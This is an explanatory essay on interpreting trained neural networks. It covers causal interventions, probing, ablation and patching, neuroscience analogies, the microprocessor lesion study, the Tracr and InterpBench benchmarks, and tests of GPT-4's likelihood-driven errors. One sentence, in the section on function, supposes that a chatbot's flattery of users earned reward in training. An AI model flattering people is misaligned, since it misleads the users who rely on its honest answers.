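# Studying trained AI systems whose inner workings are unexplained

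## Why precise measurement does not explain a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted in training, not on rules a programmer wrote. Such networks recognise faces, translate documents and, as large language models, write text and software. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how they do this. Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for causes inside the network, has taken much of its method from neuroscience and the philosophy of biology.

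The engineers who build a network choose its architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and its training objective. They keep all its weights (the numbers set by training) in a file, and they can measure its test score to a fraction of a percent. But this information doesn't explain how the network gets from a particular question to a particular answer. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call a network a black box if a person cannot work out its operations by inspecting it. By that standard, all but the simplest networks are black boxes, including those whose weights anyone can download.

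Millière and Buckner argue in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a whole language model as a single mathematical function, but the formula would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. They also object to a common mistake they call the re-description fallacy, which is to think one has settled what a language model can do by remarking that it merely predicts the next word or merely multiplies matrices. These descriptions reveal little about a model's abilities because they are equally true of models that answer well and those that answer badly.

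You can't tell from a test score how a network gets its answers, either. The network may compute them, or it may have memorised them because the test was in its training data, and the score can be the same in both cases. Millière and Buckner cite work by Zhang and colleagues showing that networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no rule to find.

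### How training sets the weights

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design of neural networks as unchanged since the first ones. Units, or neurons, pass numbers to one another along weighted links, and each unit's activation (its value on the current input) depends on the weighted sum of the activations that feed into it. If a unit receives the values 3 and 1 through weights of 0.5 and −2, the weighted sum is −0.5. Under a common rule that turns negative sums into zero, the unit's activation is then 0. If the second weight were −1 instead, the activation would be 0.5.

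Training usually starts from random weights. For a language model, the training program presents a stretch of text and compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, a token being a word or part of a word. The error, or loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token: about 1.39 if *p* was 0.25, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight changed slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

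*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Developers repeat this step over trillions of tokens. Later stages of training may reward the model for following instructions or for reasoning in writing. No one decides at any stage what a given weight is for, so the people who trained a network have no blueprint of it to consult.

Nearly all recent language models share an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons, which add their outputs to each token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

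Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For every position, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at others to get a set of attention weights, which it scales to sum to one. It then adds up the values in those proportions. These attention weights change with every input, unlike the weights fixed by training. The neurons work on one position at a time.

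After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit for "Paris" exceeds the logit for "Berlin" by 2, "Paris" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely. In many experiments, researchers report their results as logit differences.

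### Cause and correlation inside a network

Explaining an output requires finding what caused it, and the field mostly uses a definition of cause that the philosopher James Woodward developed. In Millière and Buckner's version, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of *Y*'s values, while everything else stays fixed. A causal model of a network correctly describes how the network's behaviour would change if a given part were changed.

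A neuron's activation can predict a network's output perfectly without affecting it. For example, suppose a network has one input, *x*, and two neurons, A and B. Neuron A equals *x*, neuron B equals 2*x*, and the output is 3A + 0B. A researcher who only records activations will find that B predicts the output perfectly, because the output is always 1.5 times B. This correlation exists only because both depend on *x*. Setting B to zero while leaving A alone does not change the output, but setting A to zero instead makes the output zero for every input.

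Here anyone can see the zero in the formula. In a large network, many paths lead from a neuron to the output and some cancel others, so reading the weights one by one will not reveal whether the neuron matters.

The same problem affects a popular method called probing. A researcher trains a second, usually small, program to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Davies and Khakzar discuss a second problem, which is that a powerful probe can learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more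 than the network.

A probe alone can't establish that a network uses the information the probe finds, but editing the network's activations can show this. Ravfogel and colleagues, in a 2021 study that Millière and Buckner describe, asked whether the language model BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it chooses between a singular and a plural verb. In "the keys that the guard holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer "guard". The team used probes to find directions in the activations that separate words inside such clauses from words outside them. They then edited the activation at the verb's position so that it wrongly marked the position as inside the clause, or marked it more strongly as outside, and changed as little other information as they could. BERT's agreement errors shifted in the way English grammar predicts.

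### Models that describe and models that explain

In *When mechanistic models explain*, the philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes models that explain a phenomenon from models that only reproduce it. Accuracy does not determine which kind a model is. Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen emits is λ = 3645.6 × *n*²/(*n*² − 4), with the wavelength λ in ångströms. For *n* = 3 it gives 6562 ångströms, which matches the red line in the hydrogen spectrum to within about a hundredth of a percent, but it does not explain why hydrogen emits light at that wavelength. Ptolemy's epicycles likewise predicted the positions of planets without explaining their motion.

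Craver's main case is the set of equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre. They derived the equations partly from physical laws, and the equations fit many kinds of neuron in many species. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse, because they did not know what in the membrane produced the changes the equations described. Later researchers gradually turned the description into an explanation by finding those details.

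Craver gives a practical reason to prefer the second kind of model even when the first already predicts. An explanation lets us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different, including when the familiar regularity would fail, and so it gives us more control.

Anyone who has a neural network's weights can change any value, run the program and see what happens. If an explanation were judged only by the range of such changes whose effects it lets people work out, the weights would be a perfect explanation. But Craver also holds that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be too unwieldy for prediction and control, and would not enlighten human beings, who can keep track of only so many details. Researchers want a much shorter causal model that still predicts the effects of interventions correctly, and most of the disputes in the field are about how much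 a shorter model may leave out.

Short models can also fail to explain. They often use words such as "encode", "represent" and "process" for an activity that nobody has worked out. Craver calls these filler terms, and they do harm when people forget that they are placeholders. A short model can also describe a mechanism that would produce the behaviour but is not the one at work, which Craver calls a how-possibly model, as opposed to a how-actually model. For example, a slide rule multiplies numbers using two logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way.

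The distinction between how-possibly and how-actually explanations also appears in a current dispute over whether language models explain human language. Some linguists compare the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, calling them accurate but uninformative. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) reply that a language model can at least show how a language might be learned without some supposedly necessary innate constraint. They find, however, that current models do not meet the requirements for a how-actually explanation of human speakers. Interpretability researchers are instead trying to explain the network itself, and they can check a how-possibly explanation directly by intervening on the parts of the network it names.

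### Three levels of description

A list of causes can still leave out what a system is for. David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued that we cannot understand perception by studying only neurons, just as we cannot understand flight by studying only feathers. Feathers make sense in the context of aerodynamics. In *Vision* (1982), Marr therefore asked for explanations at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

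At the computational level, one asks what the register does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, and Marr shows that the rules shoppers consider fair together define addition: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on splitting them into two piles, and returning an item should cancel its price.

The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. To add 37 and 45 in decimal, it adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1, and gets 82. A machine that works in binary adds 100101 and 101101 and gets 1010010, the same total by different steps. The implementational level is the hardware that carries out the steps, such as gears in an old cash register, transistors in a new one, or the brain of a child doing the sum.

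Marr said that the levels of analysis constrain one another only loosely. A customer who checks every receipt against the prices can become as confident as they like that a cash register adds, and still not know whether it works in decimal or binary. Likewise, a researcher can learn from test scores how well a network performs a task and still not know how it does so.

Davies and Khakzar report that earlier researchers applied the levels to the training process. For a network that learns to act by trial and error, the computational level was the task of choosing the actions that bring the most reward, the algorithmic level was the learning procedure, and the implementational level was the software. Engineers know all three, but they don't explain what the trained network does with an input. For the trained network itself, the algorithmic level is largely unknown. One can call the activations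 the representation and the pass through the layers the algorithm, but Davies and Khakzar rightly consider that trivial.

A better entry for the middle level comes from Olsson and colleagues (2022), whose work is Millière and Buckner's first case study. Some attention heads, which Olsson's team named induction heads, continue a repeated pattern. In the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a head finds the earlier "cat", attends to the token after it, and raises the probability of "sat". We can describe this procedure without mentioning any weights and use it to make predictions about untested texts.

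### What a behaviour is for and how it comes about

Biologists have long separated two meanings of "why". Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler in New Hampshire flew south on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were the mass of cold air that arrived that day and the shortening days, which had already made the bird ready to leave. The ultimate causes were that the warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter, and that its species had evolved a genetic makeup, which the local screech owl lacks, that makes it respond to such signals.

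Mayr thought that many heated arguments came from confusing the two kinds of explanation. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb objected that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland makes their legs grow even when they are far too young to leave the water. Both accounts can be true. Similarly, a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because weights that produced this completion lowered the loss in training, and also because certain components carried certain information to the last position. The first is a purpose explanation, which accounts for a behaviour by what training or selection favoured. It can suggest what a network will do well and where it will go wrong, but it does not identify any of the parts that produce the behaviour.

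In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, further divided questions about behaviour into function, mechanism, development and evolutionary history. Rahwan and colleagues adapted his questions to machines in 2019, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) restates them for AI. They apply to the warbler and to a language model roughly as follows.

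| Question | A warbler's migration | A language model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Avoids starvation in winter | Lowered the loss or earned reward in training; serves some use |
| Mechanism | Response to day length and cold | Components and activations that produce the output |
| Development | Growth from the egg, and any learning | Training data, objective and weight updates |
| Evolutionary history | Ancestry of the species | Earlier models, and the incentives that shaped them |

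The analogy fails for training, which belongs in two rows. In animals, selection over many generations shapes the genes, and development builds the individual. A network starts with little innate behaviour and, as *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out, has to learn most of what it can do, so training fills both roles. Mayr's division has some problems in biology too. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, which reassesses the division after fifty years, finds that it is still widely accepted, with good and bad consequences, and connects it with continuing debates over evolution and development.

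A biologist must infer what a trait was selected for, whereas a developer can read a network's training objective in the code and train again with a different one. But some of the network's behaviours may be by-products that did not serve the objective. "Function" is also ambiguous for networks. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1*, a summary of the 2019 proposal, ties function to the consequences that make a kind of machine more or less common. A chatbot's flattery might have earned reward in training, or it might keep customers and so help the product to spread, and these claims need different evidence.

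### Recording, ablating, patching and mapping

Most experiments on the inside of a network combine four operations. One is recording, which means saving the network's activations while it processes an input. Like recording from electrodes in a brain, this yields correlations.

In ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution to see what changes, as with a lesion in an animal. They replace the part's activation with zero or an average value, and the choice of value can affect the result.

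Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it would normally complete with "Berlin", but replaces one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and the model uses that information. Repeating the swap for each component shows where in the network the information matters.

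Mapping means working out which parts of a network are involved in a behaviour and how they connect. The architecture already specifies the full wiring diagram, so the task is to find the circuit, the small portion of the diagram that produces the behaviour.

Researchers can measure and control a trained network more precisely than neuroscientists can a brain. Neuroscientists record from a small share of an animal's neurons and can never return the brain to exactly the same state. With a network, a researcher can read every activation and repeat a run with the same result, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. Networks are also easy to copy, so a researcher can remove part of one copy, use an intact copy as the control, and later restore the missing part. All this requires access to the weights, which companies keep private for many leading models.

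Researchers with full access to a network still have to decide which parts to study. Models with billions of weights have millions of neurons, and Davies and Khakzar know of no generally accepted method for choosing among them. The neuron may not be the right unit either, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, which some researchers hope to find. Biologists study ion channels, cells, organs and whole animals, and none of these levels is more real than the others. If they are right about networks, two teams could list different parts for the same behaviour without either being wrong, and they would have to compare their lists by how well each predicts the effects of interventions.

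Networks, like brains, are also hard to explain because their parts can be redundant. Millière and Buckner note that researchers have switched off many attention heads in trained language models with little visible effect on performance. If an ablation changes nothing, the part may do no work on this task, or other parts may be able to do the same work without it. Many procedures can also solve the same task, so a mechanism found in one network may be absent from another with the same score.

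Researchers who can inspect a network's internals still need to study its behaviour. Williams and colleagues recommend mapping unusual cases and patterns of failure as part of the search for a mechanism, because different procedures tend to fail on different inputs. For example, a cash register that fails to carry gets 37 + 45 wrong but 32 + 45 right, and this pattern reveals more about how it works than its overall accuracy does.

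## A computer chip studied with the methods of neuroscience

Researchers who ablate parts of a neural network usually can't check their conclusions, because nobody knows how the network works. But they can first try the same methods on a machine that engineers fully understand, using the engineers' account as ground truth for checking the results.

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) followed a school mathematics teacher's advice to test an approach on a problem with a known solution. Lazebnik, a biologist who studied how cells kill themselves, imagined colleagues trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time from working radios. One researcher finds that the music stops when a long extendable object is removed, and names it the Most Important Component. A student elsewhere finds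 a graphite object that other, apparently identical radios need instead. A third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. All these findings are correct, but the researchers still can't explain how the radio turns radio waves into sound.

Lazebnik tests the biologists' understanding by asking whether they can now repair a broken radio. Sometimes they can, for example if one part is black and smells burnt while the same part in a working radio is red. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts have the wrong settings, and the biologists couldn't detect this from the parts' appearance or connections. A trained repairer could fix such a radio, which Lazebnik attributes to the formal, quantitative language engineers share. A circuit diagram, for example, gives a capacitor's capacitance but not its colour.

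Repair is an imperfect test of understanding, since anyone can swap a burnt part without knowing what it does. It is still a much more demanding test than listing the important components.

### The chip and what engineers know about it

Others moved the thought experiment from radios to computers. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) actually carried out the experiment on a simulated MOS 6502 processor. The 6502 and a nearly identical version of it ran the Apple I and the Atari game console.

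A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon under a microscope. From the images, they worked out how the chip's 3,510 switching transistors connect. The simulation built on this wiring diagram is accurate enough to run the original games, and Jonas and Kording used three of them, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they recorded ten simulated seconds of each one starting up.

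Engineers can explain this chip at every scale. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers hold small numbers, and an arithmetic unit combines them. The arithmetic unit contains an eight-bit adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording wanted the methods of neuroscience to lead towards this kind of description. They also mention a stricter test, related to Lazebnik's, by which we understand a region if we can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough to replace it with an artificial part.

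### Seven analyses of a known machine

**Wiring and cell types.** Jonas and Kording took an algorithm for finding types of neuron and ran it on the region around three of the chip's registers. It grouped the transistors by their connections and positions. One group contained the transistors that store a digital state from one clock tick to the next, two groups worked mostly as inverters (which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1), and another controlled transfers between the registers and a data line.

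The same two researchers had already published this result in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), as evidence that the algorithm recovers types a computer architect would recognise. In 2017 they called it superficially impressive. The groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a list of groups doesn't explain how the registers and arithmetic unit work together to run a program. The simulation would still have been impossible without the wiring diagram.

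Jonas and Kording then lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of breaking one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip. The chip's designers did not build any transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*, but a neuroscientist who found that some of the 186 stopped only that game might call them Donkey Kong transistors. These transistors carry out simple functions such as addition. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which retells the study, describes the functions as generic register and decoding operations that one program happens to use.

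Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games whose start-up code contains a certain instruction, and that one transistor matters only for that instruction. Breaking the transistor stops *Donkey Kong* from starting, while the other two games still start. The transistor is therefore a cause of the game's starting in Woodward's sense, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor is specifically for *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game that used the instruction during start-up would also fail, and a game that used it only on the second level would pass because the test ends at the first frame.

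**Tuning curves.** Neuroscientists often measure how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and compared a transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more at some brightnesses than at others. The published examples include five of these, and engineers know that none of the five is directly related to the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording think the curves probably reflect differences between stages of the game.

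**Correlations.** The team next recorded which of 64 transistors spiked together at each moment. Most pairs had almost no correlation, but the transistors were not acting independently. When the researchers shuffled the data to simulate independence, the number of transistors spiking at the same moment followed a very different distribution. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong overall coordination, and neuroscientists have often hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. But the chip produces nearly the same statistics from very simple interactions, so we can't learn much about the interactions from the statistics.

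Electrodes and brain scanners often pick up the summed activity of many neurons. Jonas and Kording imitated this kind of recording by averaging the switching of nearby transistors, and saw rhythms that differed between regions of the chip. The strength of the rhythms fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists read this pattern as a sign that a system has organised itself to the edge of a critical state, but engineers know that the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation.

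**Estimated connections.** Granger causality is a statistical method for guessing which regions influence which. It compares two predictions of a region's activity *Y*, one from its own past and one that also uses the past of another region *X*:

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*Y*(*t* − *i*) + error

*Y*(*t*) = Σ *c*ᵢ*Y*(*t* − *i*) + Σ *b*ᵢ*X*(*t* − *i*) + error

*X* "Granger-causes" *Y* if past values of *X* and *Y* together predict *Y* better than past values of *Y* alone. This doesn't show that *X* produces *Y*, since a falling barometer helps predict rain without causing it. Jonas and Kording applied a version that also takes the other regions into account to five regions of the chip. The method correctly indicated that the decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. For *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the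 registers. For *Donkey Kong* it suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and with a brain nobody would have known that such a result was wrong.

Last, the researchers recorded all the transistors at once and summarised the recordings by approximating each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns over time. They chose six patterns, because six gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose engineers know. Some of the patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

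This is probably the best result of the seven, since both signals exist and matter. But knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it adds. Jonas and Kording could label the patterns only because they had the list of 25 signals to compare them with, and no such list exists for a brain.

### Was it a fair test?

The work divided neuroscientists before it was published. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reported that some of the audience at a 2015 workshop told Jonas they had had the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

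Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told Science News that the comparison was misleading because brains have spare circuits that take over when others fail, learning changes their wiring, and evolution has specialised them over millions of years. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, he proposed the reverse experiment of studying a brain with a logic analyser, which engineers use to reverse-engineer chips. He said the analyser would fail completely, but nobody would take that as a flaw in the tool.

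Sejnowski's objection is that a tool can be good for one kind of system and useless for another. Jonas and Kording accept that we should be careful about generalising from processors to brains, but point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is small, it has one type of transistor where a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing every time. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain. Sejnowski's objection would be stronger if he identified, for each method, what brains have that makes it work there. Somebody did try to do this for lesions.

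The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) argues that games were the wrong behaviours to test, because the 6502 is a general-purpose machine and a game is software running on it. The post compares breaking transistors to see the effect on *Donkey Kong* with damaging a person's brain to see the effect on how they play *Donkey Kong*. A better study would test what the chip itself does, such as adding or fetching from memory. The post also notes that damage to a particular brain region very often removes a particular ability, which one would not expect if the brain resembled a 6502.

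Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They write that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation, and that they could run custom code to do this in future. They defend their approach by arguing that neuroscientists can rarely do the same, because even a simple task engages attention, perception and movement together. They also don't accept that locating a function amounts to understanding it.

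Other critics asked for different experiments. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting one transistor's inputs and watching its output, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to learn the logic gates, and then moving up to adders and larger modules. With the wiring diagram, this might produce a description that satisfies an engineer. I think Benster is right about the chip, so the 2017 result counts against a standard set of analyses and not against experiment in general. (Jonas and Kording themselves say they tested the "naïve use" of these methods.) The approach is harder to apply to a brain because, as Benster admits, nobody knows what a brain's modules are, or whether it has any.

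Trained networks fall somewhere between the two. They are as open to intervention as the chip, but they have no separate program that a researcher could confuse with the hardware. A reader of SelfAwarePatterns pointed out that breaking a transistor in a computer that simulates a neural network could affect every simulated neuron, whereas the equivalent of a brain lesion is removing one simulated neuron.

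The Donkey Kong mistake is still easy to make with a network. If researchers test an attention head only on capital cities, a head that copies all sorts of information may look like a head for capital cities. They can reduce this risk by testing the head on more tasks, but they can't test it on all of them. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning have borrowed from each other, cites results showing that fully understanding a network's circuits can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even twenty neurons have more than a million subsets that researchers could silence. The essay also describes "localization illusions", in which an intervention leads researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network.

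### Compiling a program into a transformer

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes a circular problem in which scientists need data to test their methods but need tested methods to judge whether the data will be useful. The chip avoided this problem because engineers had worked out how it operated decades earlier. Researchers who study language models have had to build their own test systems.

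In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) compare interpretability research with inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Their compiler, also called Tracr, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out, without any training. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. An operation on each position separately becomes a block of neurons, and one that selects other positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

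One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x" it works like this:

1. A block of neurons writes 1 at every position that holds an "x" and 0 elsewhere, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, and averages these values. The answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

To compile it, Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each can take. It translates every operation into neurons or an attention head and assigns these to layers in a workable order. It then gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weights. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two steps above.

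Every number in this model has a known meaning, so a researcher can see exactly where a method goes wrong. For example, at every layer, the residual stream records whether a token is "a" or "c". A probe could detect this perfectly, but the program never uses this information.

Compiled models are also very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they never store several variables in overlapping directions, as trained networks seem to do. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream. The model for counting "x" still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer matched the original's. The compiled version used a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position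 as a single quantity. Compression had made the model more natural, but the researchers no longer had an exact ground truth for how it worked.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to keep the known circuit and get more realistic weights. They start from a known algorithm, usually a Tracr model, and assign each of its steps to a part of a new, larger transformer. Then they train the new transformer with three penalties:

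- It must give the right answers.
- When the researchers patch a step of the algorithm with its value from another input, and patch the assigned part of the transformer in the same way, the two outputs must agree.
- When they patch a part that has no assigned step, the output must not change.

Earlier work had used only the first two penalties, and a small example shows why they are not enough. Suppose the algorithm is 3*x* + 2, and the network has an assigned part A = 3*x* + 2 and two spare parts, B = *x* and C = −*x*. For *x* = 1, the output A + B + C is 5, which is right. Patching A with its value for *x* = 4 gives 14, which is also right. But patching B alone in the same way changes the output from 5 to 8, so the supposed circuit is incomplete. The third penalty rules this out. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, spare parts had large effects in models trained without it and very little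 effect in models trained with it.

Of the collection's 86 models, 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified circuit for completing a sentence. The team used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn what to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two, but it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong. When no circuit is known, researchers have to rely on scores such as faithfulness, which can be higher for the worse of two circuits.

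I would be cautious about applying this ranking to ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained them until they passed every check perfectly. That would handicap some gradient-based methods for a reason that has nothing to do with how well they work on other models. (One gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC anyway.)

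The ground truth also depends somewhat on the type of ablation. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only parts of the intended circuit mattered. When they replaced them with zero, other parts mattered too. A part outside the circuit may add the same constant on every input, so replacing its activation with the average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes the constant. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

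The InterpBench models are tiny and each does one task, while a language model uses the same parts for a huge number of tasks. RASP programs also give definite answers, whereas language models raise and lower the probabilities of many possible tokens. A trained network may use a procedure that no programmer would think of writing, and a method that succeeds on compiled programs might not recognise it. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat passing such tests as a minimum requirement.

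A method's failure is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their small models won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, because a method might rely on something that real models have and constructed ones lack. This is the same objection Sejnowski raised, and the small gradients in InterpBench suggest that it has some merit here. Researchers can get more realistic test cases by training a full-sized language model to show a chosen behaviour, but then they know only the behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

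## Predicting a language model's errors from what it was trained to do

Researchers rarely know the mechanism behind a language model's behaviour, but they do know the main thing its developers trained it to do, which is to predict the next token in text from the internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this fact to predict which mistakes models would make, without looking at a single activation. (Autoregression is the technical name for predicting each word from the words before it.)

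Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on stored food. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have guessed this result.

The main prediction about language models is that they should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy". A few lines of code can decode any string, whether or not the result means anything.

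### Why likely answers should be easier

The argument uses Bayes' rule. The model has to find the most probable output given the input, and

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so only the other two terms matter. P(output), the prior, is how likely the candidate text is in general. P(input | output), the likelihood, measures how well the candidate fits the cipher text.

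For a perfect decoder, only one candidate has a likelihood above zero, so the prior makes no difference. But a network that learned the cipher from examples will rarely get these likelihoods exactly right. Several candidates then remain possible, and the prior affects which one the network outputs.

One of the test sentences asks, in cipher, whether some people are building a bridge "of their owl". Here is how an imperfect decoder might treat the last word, with invented numbers:

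| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| own | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The cipher text favours "owl" by 45 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 500 to 1, so "own" is about 11 times as probable overall. GPT-4 answered "own". If the decoder improved until the likelihood of "own" fell to 0.001, the product for "own" would be 0.0005 and "owl" would become the more probable answer. So the errors should become rarer as a model gets better at the task, and last longest where the right answer is least likely.

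McCoy and colleagues argue at Marr's computational level, so they do not claim that a model calculates a prior and a likelihood. A network could show the same pattern without doing anything like this calculation.

They also predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in the training text than on equally simple rare ones. They expected models to do better on likely inputs too, but expected this effect to be weaker, because an input's likelihood matters only when the model needs previous experience of that particular input.

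### The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, several of which used three sets of 100 sentences. The likely sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", came from a news site. The researchers made the second set by replacing some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, giving "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They made the least likely set by shuffling the words of the second. They used an older model, GPT-2, to check that the answers differed in probability while the cipher texts did not.

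GPT-4's accuracy was higher for likely answers on every task in this table:

| Task | Most likely answers | Least likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | 83% | 2% |
| Joining first letters into a word | 76% | 67% |

The swapping result is less clear than the others because likely answers also had likely inputs, although further experiments suggested that the answers were the cause.

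In a stricter test, the researchers predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They changed one word in each likely sentence to a similar but implausible one, as in the owl example. Both models produced the original, likelier sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode, some of its answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This is what one would expect if GPT-4 got almost no usable evidence from the cipher text and relied mostly on its prior.

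GPT-4 also did better on tasks that are more common online. It decoded 82% of sentences written in a shift cipher with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is rare online. It sorted words into alphabetical order 80% of the time and into reverse order 32% of the time. It sorted numbers into ascending order 82% of the time and into descending order 80% of the time, and web pages mention those two orders about equally often.

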